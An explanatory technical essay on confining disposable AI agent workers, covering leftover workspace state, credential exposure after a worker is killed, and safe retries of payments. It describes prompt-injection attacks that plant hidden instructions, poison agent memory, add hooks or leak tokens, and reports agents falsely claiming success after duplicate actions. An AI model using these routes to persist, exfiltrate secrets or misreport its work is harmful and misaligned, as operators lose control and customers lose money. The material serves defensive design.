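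Logs have to survive termination because investigators need to know what the worker did. But they may contain secret tokens that the worker printed, and a later agent that reads the log to find out why a task failed will also read any hidden instructions recorded there. The supervisor should remove known secrets before storing a log and treat the rest as untrusted input. It should also collect the log outside the worker, so that a hijacked worker cannot alter it.

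### Lampson's confinement rules

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. If the program gave wrong answers, the customer would at least have the answers as evidence, but if it passed the data to the program's owner, there would usually be no sign. Lampson used "confinement" to mean preventing such a program from sending information to anyone except the customer who called it.

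Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" lists ways a program might leak data to its owner. It could store the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a permanent file, or put it in a temporary file that the owner reads before the program finishes. It could encode a message in its bill, though a restricted format would limit this to a few bits or tens of bits. It could also vary its load on the computer, so that another program running there could read the message from changes in speed.

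Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information within itself between calls. He then stated a rule of total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He thought this rule sufficient but quite impractical, because programs constantly call the operating system. His workable version, transitivity, lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, but requires any other program it calls to be confined as well.

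Killing a process after each task is a good way to make the process itself memoryless. It does not have that effect on a worker whose files the supervisor keeps. Let *x*ₙ be the input to task *n* and *y*ₙ its output. A memoryless worker computes

*y*ₙ = *f*(*x*ₙ),

so only the current input matters. If the supervisor keeps a workspace, and *w*ₙ is its contents after task *n*, the worker instead computes

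(*y*ₙ, *w*ₙ) = *f*(*x*ₙ, *w*ₙ₋₁).

The output of the third task can depend on the input to the first, because the first worker could write a file that the second leaves alone and the third reads. Starting a new process for each task does not prevent this. Lampson classed permanent files as storage, separately from a program's own memory, but they have the same effect as retained memory if the next worker opens the same files.

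Transitivity matters as soon as a worker uses outside help. Suppose the refund worker sends the customer's photograph to another company for conversion. Even if the supervisor kills the worker on time, the company still has the photograph. The shop cannot confine a converter that runs on someone else's computers, so it should run the conversion inside the worker unless it decides that it trusts the company.

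Disposal does help with channels that work only while the program is running, such as the changes in speed. Lampson thought closing them completely might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting their capacity instead. A time limit also caps the total amount of data the worker can leak. If a hidden channel could carry 10 bits per second, a worker limited to two minutes could send at most 1,200 bits, enough for about 22 card numbers but not for a customer database.

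Lampson was concerned with secrecy. With agents, information left over from one task can also change what a later task does. Three kinds of retained material are examples.

### How one task can alter the next

A worker's changes to configuration files remain after it is killed if the supervisor keeps the workspace. Coding agents read instruction files such as CLAUDE.md when they start, and many support hooks, which are commands that run automatically on events such as the user submitting a request. Suppose a worker follows a hidden instruction and adds a hook to the settings in its workspace. The supervisor kills the worker but keeps the workspace. When the user later starts an unrelated task there, the agent program reads the settings and runs the command.

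A hook command that a worker adds to the settings may run with more access than the worker had. NVIDIA's security testers warn in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) that hooks, and the commands that start local tool servers, often run outside the sandbox. If the settings are part of a shared code repository, a malicious hook can also affect everyone who copies the repository.

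NVIDIA therefore makes it mandatory to block an agent from writing to its own configuration files, even those in the workspace. It also requires blocking network connections to arbitrary sites and writes outside the workspace. For many other restricted actions, NVIDIA allows a user to approve an exception, as long as the system asks again every time. It doesn't allow this for configuration files, which the user has to change by hand.

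The rule is sensible, though strict, given that developers often want an agent to update the instructions for its own project. NVIDIA observes that people who have to approve many requests get into the habit of accepting them without reading, and one careless approval here affects every later session. To enforce the rule, the supervisor has to stop the worker from creating new configuration files as well as changing existing ones.

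Operators often share a package cache among many workers to avoid repeated downloads. If workers can write to the cache, one hijacked worker can replace a package, and the altered code will run in every later worker that loads it. One of those later workers may be handling another customer's case, with permissions that the hijacked worker never had.

The supervisor can avoid this by filling the cache itself and giving workers read-only access. It can also check each package against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, recommends allowing installation only from validated repositories. It also advises against mounting shared volumes in a sandbox. If operators must mount them, it advises never mounting anything writable in a place from which a program will later run it.

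**Agent memory.** Some agents save notes for future tasks, such as a customer's preferences or the solution to an earlier problem. The notes are plain text, so changing them requires no code. A complaint to a shop might contain a hidden line that leads the shop's agent to save the note "Refunds to this address need no further checks." When a new worker handles another complaint from that address a week later, the agent program adds the note to the model's input, and the model may take it for shop policy.

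NVIDIA's testers altered the memory and instruction files of some of the agents they examined. These changes are harder to detect than changes to a program, because a false note looks much like a true one. Agent memory may also be stored in a database outside the worker, where it survives even if the whole virtual machine is destroyed. Keeping separate notes for each customer limits how far a false one can spread. If the agent program records which task wrote each note, an operator who discovers an attack can delete everything that task saved. Above all, no note should count as permission. For example, if the refund limit is set in the code that checks refunds, the agent's memory cannot raise it.

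### Discarding the workspace or exporting checked results

The simplest protection against what a killed worker leaves behind is to delete everything it could write to. The supervisor then does not have to recognize a harmful file to remove it. However, the next worker starts more slowly, and the deletion also removes any useful work.

NVIDIA recommends managing the life cycle of sandboxes but does not include this among its mandatory controls. A long-running sandbox collects downloaded software, generated scripts, cached credentials and material from earlier projects, all of which an attacker who gets in later can use. NVIDIA suggests either creating a sandbox for one task or command and then destroying it, or rebuilding a longer-lived one from a known good state on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. OpenShell, NVIDIA's own sandbox software, has an option that deletes the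 sandbox as soon as the agent's command exits.

A weekly rebuild is a poor fit for an agent that reads messages from strangers, though it may suit a programmer who works on one project with trusted files. Suppose a shop handles 3,500 complaints a week in the same workspace, and one task in a thousand leaves a harmful change. The chance of at least one harmful change in a week is 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰⁰, or about 97%. On average, about 2,530 of the week's tasks would run after the first harmful change. If each task had a new workspace, none of these changes would reach another task through the workspace. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, but at this volume disposal after every task would be the better choice even if the rate were much lower.

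Many tasks are meant to produce files, so the supervisor has to keep some output, but it can export only the expected results and then discard the workspace. For a complaint, the results might be a case record with an order number, a decision and a short explanation. For a programming task, they might be a patch, which lists changes to named files. The supervisor applies the patch to its own clean copy of the repository. It should reject changes to configuration files and links that point outside the permitted folders. A forgotten script or altered cache then disappears with the workspace, even if the supervisor never detected it.

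The supervisor should kill the group, wait until it is empty, and only then inspect and copy the files. Otherwise, a background process can change a file after the supervisor has checked it but before it makes the copy. If another machine can write to the workspace, for instance through a shared volume, the supervisor should cut off that access before inspecting the files.

Exporting takes more work than deleting, because someone has to define a proper result for each type of task. It also offers less certainty, since a patch can pass every test while adding a security flaw. NVIDIA's January guidance leaves users to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that the boundary around an agent has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on its output. By that standard, the accounting program that reads the case record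 needs protection as much as the worker's host does.

The shop's best arrangement is to discard the workspace after each complaint and export the case record as a few strictly limited fields. The explanation field is the weak point because it holds free text. If the hijacked worker copied its payment token there, the supervisor could destroy everything else and still file a working credential with the case.

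## How long credentials stay usable after the worker is killed

The payment token in that case file still works because killing a process on the shop's computer does not revoke the token at the payment service. Anyone who opens the file can send the token to the service from any computer. Access to the orders ended at 120 seconds, when the database connection closed, unless the worker had passed the connection handle to another process.

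Credentials can be copied out of a sandbox even when its isolation holds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in a software kit for AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents. Using the first, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust ran commands inside the sandbox and read the temporary credentials of the role attached to it. The Firecracker isolation held throughout. Destroying the virtual machine would have removed its copy of the credentials, but not any copy already sent elsewhere. BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach a role when the code doesn't need access to AWS.

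A supervisor can sometimes give the worker an open connection instead of a credential. In the refund example, the supervisor logs in to the database itself and passes the worker only the connection, so the database password never enters the worker. This works for services that check identity once per connection. Most web services require a credential with every request, so the worker still holds tokens for payments and mail.

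### Calculating the exposure window

A capability's exposure window depends on whether anything checks that the worker still exists. A verifier is any program that decides whether to accept the capability. Let *G* be the time the capability is granted, *E* the time it expires, and *K* the time the supervisor kills the worker. Let *r* be the revocation delay, the time from the kill until every verifier refuses the capability.

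If the verifier checks that the worker still exists, the window is

*W* = min(*E*, *K* + *r*) − *G*.

If the verifier checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, the window is

*W* = *E* − *G*.

The second formula does not contain *K*, so killing the worker sooner does not make a copied token expire any earlier. If the token is granted at 0 seconds, the worker is killed at 120 and the token expires at 3,600, a copy still works for 3,480 seconds (58 minutes) after the kill. The worker is alive for only 3.3% of the token's lifetime.

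When the supervisor makes all its grants at the start, the window for the whole task equals the longest window among them. Suppose the payment service checks on the worker with a delay of 60 seconds, while the mail service looks only at the expiry time:

| Capability | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| Database connection (handle) | 120 seconds |
| Case file (handle) | 120 seconds |
| Payment token, checked with a 60-second delay | 180 seconds |
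| Mail token, checked only for expiry | 3,600 seconds |

The task's window is still an hour, but the shop is much better off, because an hour of unauthorised email would probably do less harm than an hour of unauthorised refunds. The formula measures only time, so an operator has to judge separately what someone could do in that time.

The calculation must also include anything the worker creates with its access. If the mail token lets the worker change the account's settings, a hijacked worker could add a rule that forwards all future mail to an attacker. The rule has no expiry date, so it would keep forwarding mail after the one-hour token expires.

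Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* describes an attacker who stole more than 50,000 secrets from at least 19,000 computers over ten days in November 2026 by exploiting a known flaw in React, a library for building websites. The attacker also added a personal SSH key to compromised machines, which allows remote login. Patching React fixes the flaw but does not remove that key or invalidate the stolen secrets.

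### How fast attackers use a leaked key

Automated attackers can use a leaked key in far less than fifty-eight minutes. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 decoy container images on eight public registries, each image holding keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), the first 100 images went to Docker Hub. The median time to the first use of an AWS key was 51 seconds. Bots tried 93% of the AWS keys within five minutes and all of them within fifteen.

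If those keys had expired fifteen minutes after publication, each would still have worked the first time someone tried it. That first use was usually harmless in itself, because almost every bot began by checking with AWS whether the key was valid. About half of the internet addresses involved did nothing else.

Other attackers waited. Activity on the OpenAI keys came in small bursts, followed by several quiet weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in under a day, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that someone had checked the keys and then resold them. A one-hour expiry time would have prevented that loss but done little against the first bots.

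Permissions also mattered, since nobody ran a model with any of the second-round OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions. A public registry is one of the worst places to leave a key, whereas a token in a shop's private case file might go unnoticed until it expires. But the shop cannot rely on that if an attacker arranged for the token to be there.

### Kubernetes tokens bound to a Pod

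In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a cluster of machines, both formulas can apply to the same token. A worker can be a Pod, the basic unit of Kubernetes, which is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts and removes together. By default, Kubernetes gives each Pod a token for the API server, which programs use to inspect and change the cluster.

Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that such a token contains the Pod's name and a unique identifier. When someone presents the token, the API server looks up the Pod and refuses the request if the Pod no longer exists or if a Pod with the same name has a different identifier. Starting a replacement under the old name therefore does not make an old token work again.

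While a Pod is being deleted, its record carries a deletion timestamp. The API server sets this to the time of the deletion request plus a grace period, which gives the containers time to shut down in an orderly way and is 30 seconds by default. The API server refuses the token from 60 seconds after the timestamp, even if the record still exists. If the supervisor requests deletion at 120 seconds, the timestamp is 150 seconds and a copied token could work until 210 seconds. Usually the record disappears sooner, and the token stops working then.

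A shorter grace period narrows this gap. Setting it to zero removes the record at once, without waiting for confirmation that the containers have stopped, so the token fails immediately. The supervisor then has to check by other means whether the worker is dead.

Killing the worker's processes without deleting the Pod does not revoke the Pod's token. Kubernetes may restart a container in the same Pod, and the old token remains valid for that container and for anyone with a copy. The documentation describes no way to invalidate such a token separately, so an operator who no longer trusts it has to delete the Pod.

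All this applies only if a service checks the token with the API server. Because the token is a signed document, a service can instead check its signature and expiry time on its own, using the cluster's public key. Kubernetes warns that a service which validates tokens offline will accept one until it expires, even if the Pod was deleted long before. If the shop's payment service worked like this, an attacker could use a 3,600-second token for the full 58 minutes after the kill. For the first formula to apply, the service has to send each token to the API server for review, which adds a network request and makes payments depend on the API server being available.

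The expiry time may also be much later than the worker's configuration suggests. When Kubernetes introduced expiring tokens, many existing programs read their token once at startup and never loaded a new one. The design proposal, *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), describes a workaround in which the API server recognises the fixed lifetime requested for automatically supplied tokens, between one and two hours, and extends it to a year. The server still reports the shorter lifetime to the program, to encourage it to reload the token. The extension is on by default, and administrators can turn it off with `--service-account-extend-token-expiration=false`.

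The extension makes little difference at the API server once the Pod is gone, but it could matter a great deal at another service that validates tokens offline. Each token lists its intended recipient, called the audience. A service that checks this field will reject a token meant for the API server, but one that skips the check might accept a killed worker's token for most of a year. The operator should request a separate token for each outside service and set each token's lifetime explicitly.

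Deleting the Pod also doesn't necessarily remove credentials that the worker created. Kubernetes still lets a program with the right permissions create a stored token that never expires. A worker that can create and read stored secrets can use two minutes of access to obtain permanent access, so the supervisor should withhold those permissions.

### Self-cleansing servers

The idea of limiting an intruder's time by regularly replacing machines predates AI agents. Yih Huang and Arun Sood proposed it for internet servers in *Self-Cleansing Systems for Intrusion Containment* (2002), assuming that some intrusions would succeed unnoticed. Several servers take turns handling requests, and each regularly goes offline to return to a trusted state. The intruder loses control of a server at its next cleansing, whether or not anyone has detected the attack.

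That limit applies only to a single intrusion on one server. If each server runs for five minutes and intruders arrive at random moments, they have access for two and a half minutes on average. But restoring the server also restores the flaw that let them in, so an automated attacker who needs ten seconds to return can control the service for 290 of every 300 seconds, or about 97% of the time.

Cleansing also cannot retrieve data the intruder has copied. If the restored server must prove its identity with the same private key as before, the intruder's copy remains useful. A supervisor of disposable workers can do better by giving each new worker new credentials, provided the old ones stop working.

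### Short expiry

The easiest way to limit how long a credential stays usable after the worker is killed is to set an early expiry time. Nobody has to revoke the credential when the task ends, so the limit holds even if the supervisor crashes. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, calls for a credential that is issued for one task and expires no later than the task does.

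Matching a token's lifetime exactly to the task is difficult because the issuer sets the expiry time before anyone knows how long the task will take. Some issuers also impose a minimum lifetime. For tokens that Kubernetes places in a Pod, the minimum is ten minutes, so the refund worker's token could remain usable for eight minutes after the kill if the service validated it offline. With a fifteen-minute lifetime, the lower end of what AWS's guidance recommends, it could remain usable for thirteen minutes.

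On longer tasks, a short-lived token can expire before the work is done. DeepSeek's median container ran for 17.4 minutes, which is longer than a fifteen-minute token lasts. Many systems solve this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Putting the refresh token in the worker would defeat the purpose of short-lived tokens, because anyone who copied it could keep renewing access. The supervisor should hold it and stop renewing when the task ends. In Silverlock's design, a renewal also cannot extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore a revoked permission.

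A copied token works in full until it expires, and a session opened with it may last longer. If a service checks the token only when a connection opens, an attacker who connects one second before the token expires can stay connected afterward. Silverlock addresses a similar problem for permissions that shrink during a task by having the network controls close or reauthorise persistent connections. A service that accepts short-lived tokens should do the same when they expire.

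A worker can use a short-lived token to create a credential that expires later, unless the token's permissions exclude creating keys, adding users and changing login settings.

### Revocation and leases

Only the issuer can revoke a credential, and deleting a leaked copy does not stop the credential from working. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by researchers at GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. They hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave an AI agent access to it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. One was an AWS key that had been added in one change and removed in the next, and the agent recovered it from the earlier version in the repository's history.

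The same applies to a sandbox. If the supervisor finds the payment token in the case file, it should revoke the token at the payment service's issuer before cleaning up the file.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronamraju and Scurtescu, 2013), or RFC 7009, is the internet standard for revoking tokens. A program sends the token to the issuer's revocation address. The issuer checks that it gave the token to that program, then invalidates it. If the token is a refresh token and the issuer supports revoking access tokens, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant.

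Revocation works only if it reaches the verifiers and the supervisor has a copy of the token to revoke. A service that validates tokens offline will accept a revoked one until it expires. If a verifier instead queries the issuer but caches each response for five minutes, *r* can reach 300 seconds. The supervisor can record the tokens it hands out, but it will have no copy of a token that a hijacked worker obtained on its own.

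A lease is an issuer's record that gives a credential an identifier and an end date. Leases make record-keeping easier because the supervisor can revoke a credential by its identifier without storing the secret. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, can create a new database account for each lease and delete the account when the lease ends. Vault also records which of its tokens created which others. If the supervisor gives each task one Vault token and revokes it when the task ends, Vault also revokes the leases and ordinary child tokens that the worker obtained with that token.

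A lease covers only what its issuer created. If the worker used a database account to add a second account directly in the database, Vault has no record of the second one, and deleting the first may leave it in place. An open connection can be another gap, because some databases check a password only at login. The supervisor therefore has more to do than revoke its own list:

```
end_access(task):
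    refuse_renewals(task)
    status = end_worker(task.group)
    for lease in recorded_leases(task):
        revoke(lease), retrying until the issuer confirms
    for item in credentials_created_by(task):
        revoke(item) and close its sessions
    return status
```

The procedure refuses renewals first so that the worker cannot obtain a new token after the supervisor has made its list. It also revokes the leases when `end_worker` fails, because a process that could not be killed may still have its handles. To fill in `credentials_created_by`, the supervisor has to search the logs of every service the worker could reach. This is not easy with many services, and it is simpler to give the worker no permission to create credentials.

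Each lease should still have a short expiry time, because if the supervisor crashes before it can revoke the credential, or the issuer is unreachable, the credential stays usable until the lease expires.

### Tokens tied to a key

A third way to deal with copies is to make a token useless without a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), or RFC 9449, ties a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The client keeps the private key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a short proof signed with the private key. The service accepts the request only if the proof matches the fingerprint, so someone who finds the token in a log or a case file cannot use it.

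The benefit depends on where the private key is. If it is in the worker's memory, a hijacked worker can copy both the key and the token, and the copies can be used elsewhere until the token expires. In Silverlock's design, the harness, the trusted program that carries out the agent's tool calls, holds the key and the model never receives it. A supervisor could likewise hold the key and sign proofs for the worker on request. It would stop signing at 120 seconds, after which a copied token would be useless.

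A hijacked worker might still request proofs in advance and send them to an accomplice to use after the worker is killed. RFC 9449 includes the creation time in each proof and lets a service require a recent random value that the service chooses. To keep the worker from stockpiling proofs, the supervisor should set the creation time itself, and the service should reject old proofs.

Silverlock points out that the proof also covers only the request's method and web address, not its query parameters or body. Many payment services put a refund's amount and recipient in the body, so the same proof would fit a refund of 40 dollars to the customer or 4,000 dollars to someone else. Silverlock therefore has the harness finalize the complete request before approving it, and then send exactly that request.

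While the worker is alive, it can use a key-bound token for anything the token permits. That includes creating a new API key, which the service may issue as an ordinary bearer token that isn't bound to a key, even though the original token was.

### Proxies that add the credential outside the worker

A worker that never receives a credential cannot leak it. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in lightweight virtual machines. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the real key stays on the developer's computer, and the agent's code gets only a placeholder. When the sandbox sends a web request, a proxy on that computer intercepts it, adds the matching key and forwards the request. Anthropic's Managed Agents use a vault and a proxy for the same purpose.

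If the worker copies the placeholder into a case file, the copy is useless at the payment service but may work at the proxy, depending on how the proxy identifies its clients. If the proxy accepts the placeholder from anywhere, the placeholder becomes another bearer token with its own exposure window. The proxy should accept requests only over the worker's own network connection, and should stop when the supervisor kills the worker. The window is then *K* + *r*, where *r* is the time the proxy takes to stop.

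Until then, as with Anthropic's proxy, the worker can still use the real key. Docker warns its customers about this risk with SSH keys, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Docker Sandboxes let code inside the sandbox have a program on the host perform SSH logins, which agents need for ordinary work such as sending code to a repository. The code cannot copy the key, but it can use it for as long as the sandbox runs.

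A worker that uses a key only through a proxy, without seeing it, can still obtain a new key that works after the worker is killed. If the hidden key has permission to create other keys, the worker can send a request to create one. The proxy adds the hidden key to the request, and the service returns the new key in a reply that the worker can read. To prevent this, the proxy has to block requests that create credentials, or the operator has to store a key that lacks permission to create them.

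The proxy also has to control where it sends the key. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* describes a proxy that permits each stored key to go only to the hostname of the service that issued it. If the worker sends a request to any other host, the proxy should not insert the key. Docker Sandboxes had a similar list of approved destinations, but for eleven weeks the proxy did not check requests against it.

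### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

An agent kit is a packaged configuration, often written by a third party, that tells the proxy which services need a key. According to *CVE-2026-136998* by the security company Endor Labs, a kit that a developer had approved once could send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found the problem, and Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

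The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes how an altered kit update could redirect a developer's key without a new approval prompt or an escape from the virtual machine. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker Sandboxes asked the developer to approve a kit's request for a key and recorded the approved destinations. When the agent later made a request, however, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, and it took the destination from the current version of the kit.

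Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy Anthropic key and a server on his own computer. Twelve other built-in integrations used the same code, though he did not test them. The Hacker News knew of no attacks, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because the log showed such a connection as allowed and did not show that the proxy had added a key.

The approval was stored on the host, so it still applied when the developer deleted the sandbox and created another. Stored keys were also shared by default among all sandboxes on the computer. Deleting a suspicious sandbox would therefore have removed neither the key nor the permission to send it out.

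Kennedy scored the severity at 6.9 out of 10 and Docker scored it at 5.6, both using the current version of the standard scale. The scores differ partly because they disagree on whether to count harm to the developer's account at the company that issued the key. For anyone relying on disposable workers, that harm clearly should count, since a thief would use the key on that account.

Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, it also ignores any approval that names no destination. Docker had applied a similar rule in version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, which stopped inserting developers' custom secrets that had no listed destination. Withholding these secrets is inconvenient for users with old settings, but the alternative is to guess where a secret may go.

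The update does not protect a key that has already leaked. PCQuest advises developers to revoke and replace any key that may have leaked, and to check their bills and repositories for signs of use.

A proxy that enforces destinations correctly can still allow harmful requests, because they can go to the same address as legitimate ones. GitHub's address serves both the developer's repository and an attacker's, and the payment service's address handles both correct and fraudulent refunds. A trusted component has to examine each action before it happens to tell them apart.

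## What happens when a killed task is restarted

Even a correct 40-dollar refund can go wrong if the supervisor kills the worker while it is making the payment. The customer's case is still open, so the supervisor starts a new worker to finish it. The customer may receive 40 dollars, 80 dollars or nothing, depending on when the supervisor killed the first worker and what the new one does.

### Three moments at which the kill can come

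Suppose the supervisor writes "refund started" in its own records before the worker contacts the payment service, and "refund complete" once the worker reports success.

| When the kill comes | What the payment service has done | What the supervisor's record shows | What the customer gets if a new worker sends the refund again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the worker sends the request | Nothing | Started | 40 dollars |
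| After the worker sends the request, before it gets a reply | Possibly nothing, possibly the refund | Started | 40 or 80 dollars |
| After the refund, before the supervisor records success | Paid 40 dollars | Started | 80 dollars |

The record is the same in every row. Adding a "request sent" entry would usually identify the first case, although the worker could still be killed after sending the request and before writing the entry. The entry would not distinguish the other two cases. The only local evidence that the refund went through was the reply in the worker's memory, which the kernel reclaimed when the worker died. The payment service has its own record of the refund, but no single write can update both companies' records.

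Some customers get nothing if the supervisor never retries, and some get paid twice if it always does. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, includes cases in which an action succeeds but the reply is lost. In five workflows with no protection against repeats, simple retrying duplicated the action in all 400 runs.

### The output commit problem

A supervisor that has a snapshot could restore the old worker instead of starting a new one. Suppose it took the snapshot at 60 seconds, and the worker made the refund at 90 and was killed at 100. Restoring the snapshot returns the worker's memory to its state at 60 seconds but doesn't reverse the refund at the payment service, so the worker makes the refund again.

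Restoring a crashed program to an earlier state does not take back the messages it sent after reaching that state. Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is to save enough information before sending each message to ensure that the restored program either has a record of sending it or sends an identical copy, which the recipient can discard.

Reversing the refund would take a separate action at the payment service, and agent researchers have paid little attention to reversals like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 included any way to roll back. The share was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. These figures count three different things as rollback: restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing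 an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high for the last of these. Their survey covers publications, so it does not show how many commercial products can undo an action.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a case as closed is idempotent, but paying 40 dollars is not. A service can make payments safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. A new worker can therefore safely resend the original request with the original key in all three rows of the table.

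*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures the benefit of idempotency keys on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. At first, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. When Li extended them to every write that was unsafe to repeat, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents often missed the mistake, reporting that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

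### When a restarted model writes a new key

The key protects against a repeat only if it stays the same after the restart. A conventional program can usually reproduce its earlier request exactly, but a language model writes a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*ACRFence*, 2026) point out that hardware rounding can make the new text differ even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

In their example, an agent transfers 500 dollars to a man called Bob, using a random reference number as the key. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which crashes the agent by sending back a malformed response. The framework, the software that runs the agent, restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank pays Bob another 500 dollars. Bob can do this again, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

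Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on one model, Qwen3-32B. The bank and other services were simulated. All 10 runs that restored the agent from a checkpoint made a duplicate commit, compared with none of the 10 runs without restoration. The comparison shows that restoration caused the duplicates, but ten trials are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen elsewhere. A true rate of 70% could still produce ten out of ten. The researchers had also placed the checkpoints just before the irreversible action.

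Li's agents rarely changed their keys. In tests where the first request was still on its way, they reused the original key in 432 retries, causing no duplicates, and wrote a new key in two, both of which produced a duplicate. Li's agents probably differed because they still had the earlier conversation, including the first key, whereas restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint removes that part of the conversation. A fresh worker is likely to have the same problem unless its supervisor supplies the old key.

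ACRFence is a proposed remedy that would log every irreversible tool call and, after a restoration, have a second language model compare each new call with the log. If a new call had the same purpose as a logged one, the agent would get the recorded result. If they differed, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block the new call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not implemented or evaluated it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be fooled by an attacker.

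### Recording the intent and fixing the key

Keeping the model out of the retry is simpler. Before the first attempt, trusted code gives the action an identifier, such as "case 812, first refund", and chooses a key. It saves both with the complete request in a durable ledger outside the worker. If the shop uses a mediator, it can keep this ledger.

```
perform(action_id, request):
    entry = ledger.find(action_id)
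    if entry is missing:
        entry = ledger.save(action_id, request, key = random_key())
    else if entry has a result:
        return entry.result
    else:
        result = service.look_up(entry)
        if result is found:
            ledger.record(action_id, result)
            return result
        if service does not accept keys:
            return ask_a_person(entry)
    result = service.send(entry.request, entry.key)
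    ledger.record(action_id, result)
    return result
```

After a restart, the trusted code sends the saved request regardless of what the new model has written. But if the new model's request has a different amount under the same identifier, the code should stop and report the mismatch. The ledger must also allow only one entry per identifier, in case two workers start at once. An ordinary session log can serve as the ledger only if it saves the entry before the trusted code sends the request.

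*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes another way to keep the model from choosing the key. The software computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. This needs no stored key, but a retry in the next block gets a different one. With one-hour blocks, a retry five minutes after the first attempt has a one-in-twelve chance of falling in the next block. A restarted model could also change the key by rewording the request. Two genuine 40-dollar refunds in the same block could get the same key, and the service would then pay only one. A saved key tied to the case avoids these problems.

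Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a combination of a ledger, fixed keys and a query to the service. Xu crashed the software before and after actions took effect, and checked the results against a separate record at the target. In 200 trials involving crashes or repeated requests, the full system produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions produced 117.

Tests also removed one part of the system at a time. Without the ledger and its related checks, none of the 170 effects in one comparison had a matching completed entry in the system's own records. With the ledger but without the query, the system produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome of any of 100 crashes that came after the effect. In the refund example, the customer would have the money while the shop's case remained open.

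The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected version, partly because it also kept a sealed audit trail. For a shop that issues a few refunds a minute, the slowdown is minor. Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the tests used a single computer and a test database instead of a real payment service. More importantly, Xu replayed saved model responses, so the results do not cover a restarted model that writes a different request. The design handles that case only if it reuses the saved request.

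### Querying the service before a retry

When a service does not accept keys, the supervisor can check the service's records for the refund. If the refund is not there, the request may have failed, may still be pending, or may have succeeded without appearing in the records yet (*RetryBench*, 2026).

Li proves that repeated checking cannot solve this unless the delay has a limit. The proof compares a case where the network loses the request with one where the request takes effect *δ* seconds after the worker stops waiting for a reply. Until the effect becomes visible, every query gives the same answer in both cases. A supervisor that always completes the refund in the first case must retry by some time *T*. If *δ* is long enough that the refund is still invisible at *T*, the supervisor also retries in the second case and pays twice. If the service guarantees a maximum delay of *Δ* and its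 records lag by at most *λ*, the supervisor can safely wait *Δ* + *λ* seconds, check once more, and retry only if there is still no refund.

Better models do not remove this limit. The six strongest models in Li's main comparison produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs when the action had finished and only the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate in the second case, at 25%. In another test, where the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result 84% of the time and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. When software automatically attached a key to every write, the result was right 94% of the time and runs took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes.

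If the service accepts no key and guarantees no maximum delay, a person should decide whether to repeat the write. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of non-idempotent writes that they could look up, but 13% of writes when the service had no lookup function. In the latter case, they usually asked a human operator. Li's simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a shop employee may have to call the payment company to find out.

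### What agent frameworks do when a task resumes

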